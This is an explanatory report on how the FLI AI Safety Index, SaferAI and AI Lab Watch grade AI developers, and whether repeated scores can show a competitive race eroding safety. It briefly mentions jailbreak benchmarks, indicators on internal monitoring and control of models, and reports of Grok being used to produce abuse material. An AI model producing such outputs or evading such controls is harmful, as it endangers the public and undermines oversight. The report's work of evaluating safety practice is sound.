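# External scorecards of AI developers' safety practices as evidence of a race

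## What are the safety scorecards, and why might they reveal a race?

A safety scorecard is a published assessment in which an outside body scores or grades AI companies on their safety practices in a way that allows comparison. It might cover how they test new models for dangerous abilities, or who inside the company can stop a release. Three scorecards have covered the leading developers since 2024. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, publishes the AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how companies manage risk. AI Lab Watch, a website run by one person, published scores until September 2025. The scorecards' makers mainly wanted to tell the public how the companies compare. But because they have graded many of the same companies more than once, the scores might also be evidence on whether competition between AI developers is weakening their safety practices.

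### The claim that competition erodes safety

Race dynamics are the pressure on AI developers to move faster, or to spend less on safety, because rivals may get ahead. Suppose a company has a new model ready and its safety team asks for two more months of testing. The company would lose sales during the delay, and customers to whoever releases first. If the tests prevented some harm, much of the benefit would go to people outside the company, such as people who would otherwise have been defrauded. So each company has a reason to test less than it would if its rivals were waiting too, and each knows that its rivals face the same choice. The predicted result is safety erosion, in which companies do less, or commit to less, over time to keep their AI systems safe.

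The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park, says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may" face a disadvantage against firms that put speed first. It adds that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share, and that countries may hold back on safety measures if they think other countries are doing without them. The report's passage on competition describes these incentives but doesn't measure how far any company has acted on them. It also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, with little evidence so far on how well those work in the long run.

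Experts still take the danger seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds, in which participants could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. On a severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), competitive dynamics scored 3.49, level with the most severe risk on the list. Assuming business as usual, the experts put the chance of it causing catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths) within five years at 16.6%. With practical countermeasures in place, competitive dynamics was no longer among the risks above 10%, so the panel seems to have thought it more tractable than some of the others. As Saeri and colleagues stress, these are beliefs about the future, and they don't show whether any company has already cut corners on safety.

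The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that, within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that the head of Google DeepMind has also said he would support a pause. All three attached a similar condition, that several well-resourced companies in countries including the United States and China would have to stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms, and none offered to stop first. Executives would say this whether they sincerely felt trapped in a race or wanted a respectable reason to continue.

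Competition could improve safety as well as weaken it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. Such a company might spend more on safety because a rival looks safer. It is hard to find out which effect is larger.

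### Why the erosion is hard to see from outside

An investigator with full access would look at the number of people who work on safety, the share of computing power they get, the days between the end of training and release, and the warnings that managers overruled. Companies keep most of this private. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but that much of this information never reaches outsiders. Companies have legitimate reasons for some of the secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property and security. The leading companies also use models internally that are more capable than the ones they sell. Outsiders can't rely on accident counts either, because incident reporting is too patchy to show how consistently companies apply their safeguards.

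Even with full access to a company, researchers could not observe how it would have behaved without rivals. The next best method is to track several companies over time and see whether their practices weaken as competition grows. Scorecards are attractive for this because someone has already tracked the companies and reduced scattered documents to numbers.

### Who runs the scorecards

In the first edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI Safety Index* (2024), published late that year, seven outside experts graded six companies. The index now comes out twice a year, with further editions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The fourth edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and the Chinese firms Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. FLI, whose stated goal is to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, is also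 a campaigning organisation. Axios (2026), in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, noted that it has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. Using outside graders partly addresses the worry that FLI's campaigning could bias the grades.

SaferAI released its first ratings on 2 October 2024. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported that the six companies rated scored from 0 (xAI) to 2.2 (Anthropic) out of 5, and that most of SaferAI's funding came from Founders Pledge, a nonprofit, and the investor Jaan Tallinn. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told Chow that the ratings were meant to fill a gap until governments did such assessments themselves. A second round in July 2025 used a new scale, with 65 criteria each scored from 0 to 100%, according to Semafor (2025) in *AI risk management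 practices are severely lacking*. Stelling and colleagues extended the exercise to twelve companies that December.

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in spring 2024. In the launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he described it as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". He listed actions that developers could take to improve safety, and scored some developers against the list. In May 2025 he replaced the scorecard with a new one whose content he had redone from scratch. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, admitted that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why there were then so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and much better than any existing substitute. He stopped updating the site in September 2025, so its record is short, and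 the change of scorecard splits it in two.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Much of what the scorecards grade is text, most importantly the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. A framework usually centres on if-then rules, in which the company names a dangerous capability and says how it will test for it and what it will do if a model has it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a version of OpenAI's framework in which one such capability is giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with that capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the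 risk.

Frameworks became common after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. Such conditions form a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if stated dangers appear without adequate safeguards. This promise matters more than most other clauses to the question of a race, because it would disadvantage a company most if its rivals kept going.

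Frameworks are especially useful for detecting erosion because they are public and companies revise them, so a reader can compare two versions and see what was removed. But they describe what a company says it will do, which may differ from what it does. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and find that evidence on whether such practices reduce risk in the real world remains limited. This activity in a year of fierce competition counts somewhat against the view that safety practices are simply declining, though a company can publish a longer policy while running shorter tests.

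Frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary. As Stelling and colleagues explain, companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to promise less, regardless of what their rivals do.

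### What repeated grades could add

Expert reviewers for the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard wrote of companies that could not resist profit-driven incentives to cut corners. But a single edition cannot show that safety practices have eroded, because a company that never did much would also get a low grade. By the fourth edition, one of the graders, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, was claiming that things had changed. The institute quotes him as saying that the capabilities race "has become more extreme" and that companies have backed away from earlier commitments. Checking such a claim requires panel data, which here means measurements of the same companies repeated at several dates.

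An invented example shows what such data can do. Three companies receive scores out of 100 at three dates.

| Company | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | Early 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 70 | 66 | 60 |
| Birch | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| Cedar | 30 | 34 | 38 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 49 |

Across the rows, Alder has lost 10 points and Cedar has gained 8. These changes are not visible in the last column alone, where Alder scores highest of the three, or in the average, which barely moves. Comparing each company with its own past also removes the effect of its permanent characteristics, such as its size or home country, as long as they affect its score equally at each date.

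Now suppose that Alder faced a strong new rival from mid-2025 and Cedar did not. Alder's change minus Cedar's is (60 − 70) − (38 − 30) = −18 points. If the two companies' scores would otherwise have changed by the same amount, −18 points is an estimate of the rival's effect on Alder's score. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, which may be wrong. Cedar may have risen only because it started so low and had easy improvements to make.

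The table also shows how a careless comparison goes wrong. Add a fourth company that scores 10 in early 2027, and the average for that date falls from 49 to about 39 although no company has changed at all. FLI went from six companies to nine, so the danger is a real one. The remedy is a matched comparison, which uses only the companies and indicators present at both dates. (An indicator is a single item that a scorecard looks at, such as whether a company runs bug bounties.)

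### Four conditions

A fall in a scorecard's scores counts as evidence that competition is eroding safety only if the scorecard meets four conditions. The following sections test each one.

1. The scorecard measures safety practice and not something else. Campos said that xAI got its zero in 2024 because it had published barely anything about risk management. A company with no safeguards would earn that score, and so would a company with decent safeguards that kept quiet about them. If scores mostly track disclosure, a rise may mean only that a new law made companies write more down.

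2. It uses the same yardstick each time. SaferAI moved from a five-point scale to percentages, and AI Lab Watch started again from scratch. FLI had 42 indicators in 2024 and has 37 now. It says that it has held them largely stable, and 35 of the 37 do come from the edition before, but that says little about the distance back to the first.

3. Its error is smaller than the changes it reports. Suppose two equally qualified panels, given the same evidence about Alder, would typically differ by five points. The drop from 70 to 66 could then be an accident of who was grading, while the drop to 60 would be harder to explain away. Three of the seven people who graded for FLI in 2024 were no longer on the panel in July 2026.

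4. The changes can be tied to competition. A company may rewrite a commitment because the law has changed, because new leadership cares less, or because its researchers have learned that the old rule made no sense. Stelling and colleagues complain that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. Evidence of a race would have to go further than a lower score. It might be a larger fall at companies under more pressure from rivals, or a policy in which the company itself gives its rivals as the reason.

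## How does the FLI AI Safety Index arrive at a grade?

FLI's staff choose the companies and indicators and collect the evidence, and outside experts then grade the companies. In the fourth edition, from July 2026, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and three of the nine companies failed.

### Choosing the companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) aims to grade the companies with the most capable models, plus any that used to have them and are still investing in new ones. For this edition, FLI used the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but FLI kept it for one more edition because the company had kept investing in research towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than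 people).

Inclusion in the index therefore depends partly on keeping up in the race. If a developer slowed down for safety and its models fell in the rankings, FLI might eventually drop it, and later scores would not reflect its decision to slow down.

### Indicators and evidence

FLI sorts its 37 indicators into six domains, and each domain gets its own grade.

| Domain | Number of indicators | What they cover |
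|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; how hard the testers push the model to reveal them; trials of whether a model helps people do harm; independent review of the tests; outside testing before release; bug bounties |
| Current harms | 9 | Four sets of safety benchmarks; protection of safeguards against fine-tuning (further training that could remove them); watermarks on AI output; user privacy; major incidents and the company's response; military use |
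| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company's framework identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and assigns responsibility for them |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for extreme risks; monitoring and control of models inside the company; published safety research; support for outside researchers |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure; openness of the whistleblowing policy; quality of that policy; treatment of past whistleblowers |
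| Information sharing | 10 | Publication of system prompts and of intended model behaviour; reporting to the G7; signing the EU code of practice; the Seoul commitments; FLI's survey; the October 2025 superintelligence statement; incident reporting; leaders' openness about extreme risks; lobbying on safety laws |

The indicators on major incidents and military use are new in this edition. The four on safety frameworks follow a scheme from SaferAI.

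FLI's staff gathered public material up to 3 June 2026, including companies' technical reports, research papers, policies, interviews, testimony to legislators and benchmark results. They preferred companies' own documents, but drew on investigative journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) names Sabina Nong, an FLI researcher, as the person who led this work. On 20 April FLI had also emailed the nine companies a survey of 35 questions on matters they rarely make public, and five answered. Sixteen questions concern whistleblowing. Others cover outside testing, safety teams and how companies use their own models before release, and two are about whether the outside testers have financial or other ties to the company.

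The staff then put everything into six grading sheets, one per domain. For each indicator, a sheet gives a definition, a paragraph on why it matters, and FLI's findings for each company. Each sheet also summarises relevant laws, which FLI offers reviewers as context, not as a marking scheme. The summaries include Chinese rules, since Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary promises partly because their government sets expectations in other ways.

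### Two indicators in full

HELM Safety, a benchmark from Stanford University, is typical of the indicators that rest on tests of models. It consists of five tests that together cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception:

- HarmBench measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.
- SimpleSafetyTests consists of plainly dangerous requests.
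- AnthropicRedTeam measures how a model holds up when people deliberately probe it for harmful answers.
- XSTest checks whether a model can refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.
- BBQ looks for social bias in the answers to questions.

On BBQ, an answer counts as right only if it matches the correct one exactly. On the other four tests, two language models judge the answers. Each test gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest, and the overall score is an average of these.

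FLI retrieved the results on 31 May 2026. Alibaba's Qwen model came first with 0.98, just ahead of OpenAI's (0.97) and Anthropic's (0.96). Google DeepMind and xAI had 0.87 each, Z.ai 0.81, DeepSeek 0.80 and Mistral 0.67, and Meta had no result. Google DeepMind's 0.87 is the average of four scores and leaves out a fifth, its Gemini model's 0.00 on BBQ. With the zero included, the average is 0.70. A zero on an exact-match test probably means that the model answered in the wrong format, so it may be right to leave it out. But a reviewer who counted it would place Google DeepMind close to Mistral.

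FLI judges System Prompt Transparency, by contrast, from documents. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a company gives its model before the user types anything. For full transparency, FLI expects a company to release the exact prompts it uses, keep a version history and explain its main design choices. FLI reasons that outsiders can't easily verify claims about a model's safety without knowing its instructions.

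Only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and xAI, showed any transparency about their system prompts. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude website and phone apps since August 2024 and has promised to log its changes to them. Simon Willison, a software developer, found that the published text leaves out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. xAI began publishing its prompts after two unauthorised changes to them in 2025, one of which led its Grok chatbot to make racially charged statements. It last updated the collection in December 2025. Each of the other seven companies has a one-sentence entry recording no transparency on system prompts.

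The sheets don't always describe the same version of a company's model. For xAI, the HELM results are for Grok 4.3, while the evidence on dangerous capabilities concerns Grok 4.1.

### How the reviewers grade

On 3 June FLI sent the sheets and the survey answers to seven volunteer reviewers. Russell, Sharon Li, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj are academics who work on machine learning or AI safety. Yi Zeng is a professor at Renmin University of China and heads a Beijing institute for AI safety, and Robert Trager directs an AI governance institute at Oxford. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

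Each reviewer gives each company one letter grade for a whole domain, so no one grades HELM Safety or system prompts separately. FLI assigns reviewers to domains that match their expertise, so not all of them grade every domain. Reviewers can add short justifications, some of which FLI quotes anonymously. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, which lets reviewers be frank about powerful companies but prevents outsiders from checking how much the reviewers disagreed.

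FLI gives the reviewers a short scale for each domain. For risk assessment, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations, strong independent review and no potential for serious harm. A C means partial assessments with little outside input and serious harms mostly under control, and an F means no credible assessment and uncontrolled serious harm. Each letter therefore covers both the quality of a company's testing and its success in controlling harm, but the scale includes no rule for grading a company that tests very well and controls harm badly.

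These standards are absolute, so all nine companies could fail. This is essential for detecting erosion, since grading on a curve would hide any decline the companies shared. But the "state-of-the-art" standard rises as the field learns, so a company that ran the same tests every year could lose marks without becoming less careful.

FLI sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, and the reviewers' discretion seems to matter a lot. Alibaba Cloud got a C- for current harms although it ranked first on HELM Safety. xAI and Google DeepMind tied on that benchmark, but Google DeepMind got a C for the domain and xAI an F. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material on a large scale, which most people would probably agree should outweigh a benchmark score. Military use is a more awkward case, because reviewers explicitly weighed it only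 against Anthropic, although FLI found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on it. Anthropic's B- was still the best grade in the domain. FLI concedes that letting experts choose their own weights is in tension with keeping the grades consistent.

### From letters to a score

To average the grades, FLI converts letters to numbers on the scale that American universities use. An A is 4.0, an A- is 3.7, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. A domain score is the average over the reviewers who graded that domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so each domain has equal weight whether it has four indicators or ten.

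The full results for July 2026 are below. The "Average of letters" column is a separate calculation based on the six printed domain grades, and the last two columns are FLI's.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Average of letters | Overall score | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 | 2.66 | C+ |
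| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 | 0.47 | F |
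| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic's six domain letters convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but FLI's published overall score is 2.66. FLI probably calculates the overall score from the exact domain averages, which it rounds to get the printed letters. It seems to always round down, so that a domain average of 2.65 becomes a C+ even though a B- is much closer. The letters give a lower figure than the published score for all nine companies, whereas rounding to the nearest letter should make some companies' letters too high and others' too low. In its two-page summary, FLI also calls the numbers "grade boundaries", which suggests that a company has to reach 2.7 to get a B-.

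The overall grades in the table all fit this rule. On this reading, OpenAI, with 2.28, missed a C+ by 0.02, and xAI, with 0.65, missed a D- by 0.05. (The text of FLI's report gives OpenAI a C+, but the table gives it a C.) Rounding to the nearest letter would have raised six of the nine overall grades. Anthropic would have received a B-, and only Mistral would have failed. So FLI's finding that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe, depends partly on the rounding rule.

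Very small changes in reviewers' opinions can also change a company's letter grade. If four reviewers graded each domain, and two of them had each raised one of OpenAI's grades by a single step, say from a C to a C+, OpenAI's score would have risen by 0.025, enough for a C+ overall. The letters can also put companies in the wrong order. Z.ai's domain letters have a lower average than Alibaba Cloud's, although its overall score is slightly higher. For panel data, it is therefore better to compare the scores and ignore the letters where possible.

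The choice of domains also affects the results. FLI includes existential safety, meaning readiness for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, while acknowledging that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. Including this domain makes the industry look worse but doesn't change the order of the top four companies. Without it, the average of Anthropic's letter grades would rise from 2.55 to 2.80.

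### Is FLI a fair rater?

FLI wants governments to restrict AI development, and bad grades help its case. In October 2025 it introduced an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, reported more than 50,000 signatories. Fortune (2025) reported that they included Prince Harry and the former Trump aide Steve Bannon, and that FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, wants something like the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator, for AI. In February 2026 FLI announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal AI safety rules. Nong told Krishan that letting companies govern themselves is inadequate and that they will take back more and more of their promises. The evidence she collected may have led her to this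 view, but it is a strong view for the person in charge of that evidence to hold.

FLI says it leaves the grading to an independent panel whose members it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But FLI still picks the panel, the indicators and the evidence, and the sheets include its own arguments for why each indicator matters. FLI publishes the sheets in full, which at least lets critics look for omissions.

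Axios pointed out that several of the reviewers share FLI's concerns about advanced AI. Krueger initiated a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Taking seriously a danger they study professionally doesn't make the reviewers bad judges, but the grades would be more persuasive if the panel included a sceptic or two.

A steady bias among reviewers would matter less for judging whether companies are racing, because it would cancel out when each company's grades are compared with its own past grades. It would be a bigger problem if reviewers became harsher over time, perhaps because they were more alarmed about what the models can do. A company's grade could then fall even if its practices hadn't changed.

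Two of the ten information-sharing indicators look self-serving. One records whether a company completed FLI's survey, and the other records whether it endorsed the superintelligence statement that FLI had introduced. FLI argues that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint. But a company could be very careful with its models and still think a ban is bad policy, so its opinion of the ban is an odd measure of its safety. The survey is easier to defend because the answers give reviewers information they couldn't get elsewhere.

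These two indicators probably made little difference. If a reviewer gave all ten indicators in the domain equal weight, moving from an F to an A on both would raise the domain grade by 0.8 and the overall score by 0.13. That would lift xAI to a D-, but reviewers can ignore the indicators altogether. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a D for information sharing, even though Z.ai completed the survey and its chief executive signed the statement. Alibaba Cloud didn't respond to the survey, and FLI found no signatories there.

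Mistral, which came last, had a different complaint. It told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open models like its own, which anyone can download and modify. It said its business customers decide how to deploy the models and can build in the safety controls they need. Mistral is right that openness lowers scores. One indicator covers whether users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and companies that release their best models openly do badly on it. Benchmarks of a model as released also don't measure the controls that Mistral's customers add. But Z.ai also releases its best model openly, and it came fifth. Mistral also hasn't published the safety framework it promised at the Seoul summit, which its customers can't do for it.

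The Future of Life Institute presents the index as a counterweight to competition, which "may reward profits over safety", and hopes that comparable grades will put reputational pressure on companies. Tegmark, who is not a neutral source, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies.

Professor John McDermid, who directs the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), gave some outside support for low grades in the university's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024). He wasn't surprised by the results of the first edition, in which no company scored above a C. He wrote that it was hard to see how companies could score well, because leading AI models are very complex and the companies' frameworks emphasised testing after development over "design for safety". For AI that controls physical systems, such as aircraft, he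 recommended several layers of protection that don't themselves rely on the AI. For general-purpose online tools, he thought that testing for broad harms and guarding against them was the only realistic approach for now. He also called for a stronger science of evaluation.

McDermid did not grade the companies, so his comments support low grades in general more than any particular letter. His criticism also applies partly to the index, since all six risk-assessment indicators concern testing models that already exist. If companies score badly because nobody yet knows how to design such models to be safe, they would get low grades even without any competition.

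## How do SaferAI and AI Lab Watch score companies?

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both split safety into many small items, score each one and take a weighted average. Readers can therefore trace a company's overall score back to particular judgements, which is harder with the letter grades in the FLI index. SaferAI now looks only at safety frameworks, while AI Lab Watch also gave companies credit for things they had done, such as publishing safety research.

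### SaferAI's criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, set out the method behind SaferAI's current scores. It adapts risk management from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions:

- Risk identification covers how a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
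- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and the thresholds at which it must act.
- Risk treatment covers security against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control, and checks that all of these keep working.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits the company and what it tells outsiders.

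Each dimension counts for a quarter of the overall score. Within each dimension, SaferAI weights the criteria by how important it thinks they are. A company can earn full marks on some criteria in more than one way, for instance by testing its models rigorously itself or by getting outsiders to do it.

SaferAI wants companies to set thresholds in pairs, naming a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability, and stating how strong safeguards must be once a model shows that sign. Stelling and colleagues suggest, for example, that jailbreaks should succeed less than 1% of the time. If the safeguards can't reach the required strength, the company should pause. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds for its safeguards against misuse.

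### How a company earns 0, 25 or 75%

SaferAI scores companies on each criterion at one of seven levels. To meet criterion 2.1.1.1, for example, a company must define its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept, for every kind of risk it covers. It could express this as economic damage for cyberattacks and as a number of deaths for biological weapons, but a description in words is enough.

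| Score | General meaning | Risk tolerance (criterion 2.1.1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No mention | The framework contains nothing on how much risk the company would accept |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged | Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with sparse detail | Five companies |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps | xAI gives figures for misuse (over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but nothing for loss of control |
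| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps | Meta describes the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent in each area of risk |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive | No company |
| 100% | Highest possible standard | No company |

A framework might get 25% if it loosely described unacceptable harm for one kind of misuse and left out the others. Meta got 75% for describing outcomes such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams.

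A stricter companion criterion also requires a company to state what probability of harm it would tolerate. No company scored more than 10% on it. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

An explicit tolerance would be very useful for detecting erosion. If a company promised to keep the yearly chance of such a disaster below 1 in 10,000 and later changed this to 1 in 1,000, anyone could see that it had weakened its promise. If it instead replaced "severe harm" with "serious harm", nobody outside the company could be sure what had changed.

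The levels are closer together at the ends of the scale because, according to SaferAI, distinguishing no mention from a bare mention requires more precision than judging the middle. A single step can change a criterion's score by 10 to 25 points. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, a drop from 50% to 25% on one of them would lower the overall score by about 0.4 points, and five such drops would lower it by about two.

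The wide steps in the middle of the scale can also hide changes. Meta clearly commits to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Both got 50% on pausing, so a company might move some way from a promise like Meta's towards one like xAI's without lowering its score.

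### The difference between "will" and "may"

SaferAI gives lower marks for discretionary wording, such as "we may consider" in place of "we will", because it thinks a framework should let outsiders know in advance what a company will do. Google DeepMind, for example, describes safeguards that it "may include" once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. On some criteria, a company with softer promises can recover marks by letting outside auditors check what it does.

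A company's lawyers could thus lower its score by changing "will" to "may", even if its engineers' work stayed the same. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but think this comes with the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. Such a change would weaken the company's commitments, which is a form of safety erosion, but the company might not have cut any testing.

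SaferAI's scale slightly blurs the distinction between a company's written framework and its implementation. It defines 90% as an implementation that appears "complete, robust, and mature", although the researchers see only the framework. They also acknowledge that they check whether a commitment is present and can't tell whether it is any good. A company could score well for having thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

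### Who does the scoring

One SaferAI researcher scored three of the dimensions, and another scored risk governance. Two more then reviewed every score to check that the reasons were sound and that the team had treated companies consistently. With 12 companies and 65 criteria, there were 780 scores. For each one, SaferAI publishes quotations from the framework, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, more than 100,000 words in total. SaferAI is much more open than FLI's panel, whose individual grades are confidential, and a company that disputes a score can point to the exact mistake.

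The researchers discussed the scores until few disagreements remained, so the published numbers don't show how much they disagreed at first. The numbers therefore give no estimate of inter-rater reliability, the degree to which different graders give the same company the same score on the same evidence. Comparisons between governance and the other dimensions are slightly less certain, because a different person did the initial scoring for governance. Four companies' governance scores also differ by one point between two of the paper's tables.

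### Results for twelve companies

SaferAI rated the twelve companies that had kept their promise at the Seoul summit to publish a framework.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
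| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median score is 18%. Companies without a framework are missing from the table, including Mistral and Z.ai, which both signed the Seoul commitments. If Mistral published a very thin framework, the median would probably fall, even though Mistral would have committed to more than it has now.

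Anthropic leads narrowly because of its governance score. It has an executive responsible for carrying out its framework, a channel for staff to report violations anonymously, and a trust outside the board that sees its safety reports. Without governance, OpenAI would come first, averaging about 33% on the other three dimensions to Anthropic's 29%.

xAI's scores are the most lopsided. It published five concrete steps by which someone might use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon, and SaferAI considers this the best published account of how a risk could unfold. But on protecting its models from theft, xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and SaferAI gave it 0%. Amazon got 74% for nearly three pages on the same subject, including the encryption standards it uses.

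All twelve companies scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, and none scored above 10% for having a process to find entirely new kinds of risk.

These scores are low, but SaferAI chose ambitious criteria, based on industries that have had decades to learn from accidents, so 34% isn't equivalent to a failing exam mark. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural for a field this young.

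### The peer ceiling

SaferAI also calculates a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. Suppose there are only two companies and two equally weighted criteria. One company scores 75% and 10%, and the other scores 25% and 50%. Their overall scores are 42.5% and 37.5%, but the peer ceiling is the average of 75% and 50%, which is 62.5%.

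The paper puts the ceiling for the twelve real companies at 54% in the abstract and summary of the revised version, but still at 51% in the main results. The difference comes from the risk analysis and evaluation dimension, where the ceiling is 39% in one place and 28% in the other. Averaging the four dimensions gives 54% if 39% is used and 51% if 28% is used. The 54% figure must be correct, because 28% is just OpenAI's score for that dimension, and other companies beat OpenAI on some of the criteria within it, as Meta did on risk tolerance.

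A company that adopted all the best practices already written down by someone in the industry would score 54%, three times the median. This weakens any company's claim that SaferAI's demands are unrealistic, though no company has adopted all these practices, and the combined burden may be much greater than that of any one. Some of the best marks also come from companies well behind the leaders. Cohere, which came last overall, scored highest for ranking risks by likelihood and severity. Naver, a South Korean internet company, got 90% for promising to test its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Companies can probably make such promises more easily when no rival is about to release a better model.

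The peer ceiling is also a poor measure of change over time. Adding a thirteenth company to the scorecard could raise the ceiling but not lower it. And if Anthropic dropped a commitment that another company had made just as firmly, the ceiling would not change.

### SaferAI's part in G42's framework

SaferAI discloses in a footnote that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that came third. G42 scored 90% for its commitment to yearly external audits and 90% for having a management committee on AI risk, a criterion on which no other company scored more than 25%.

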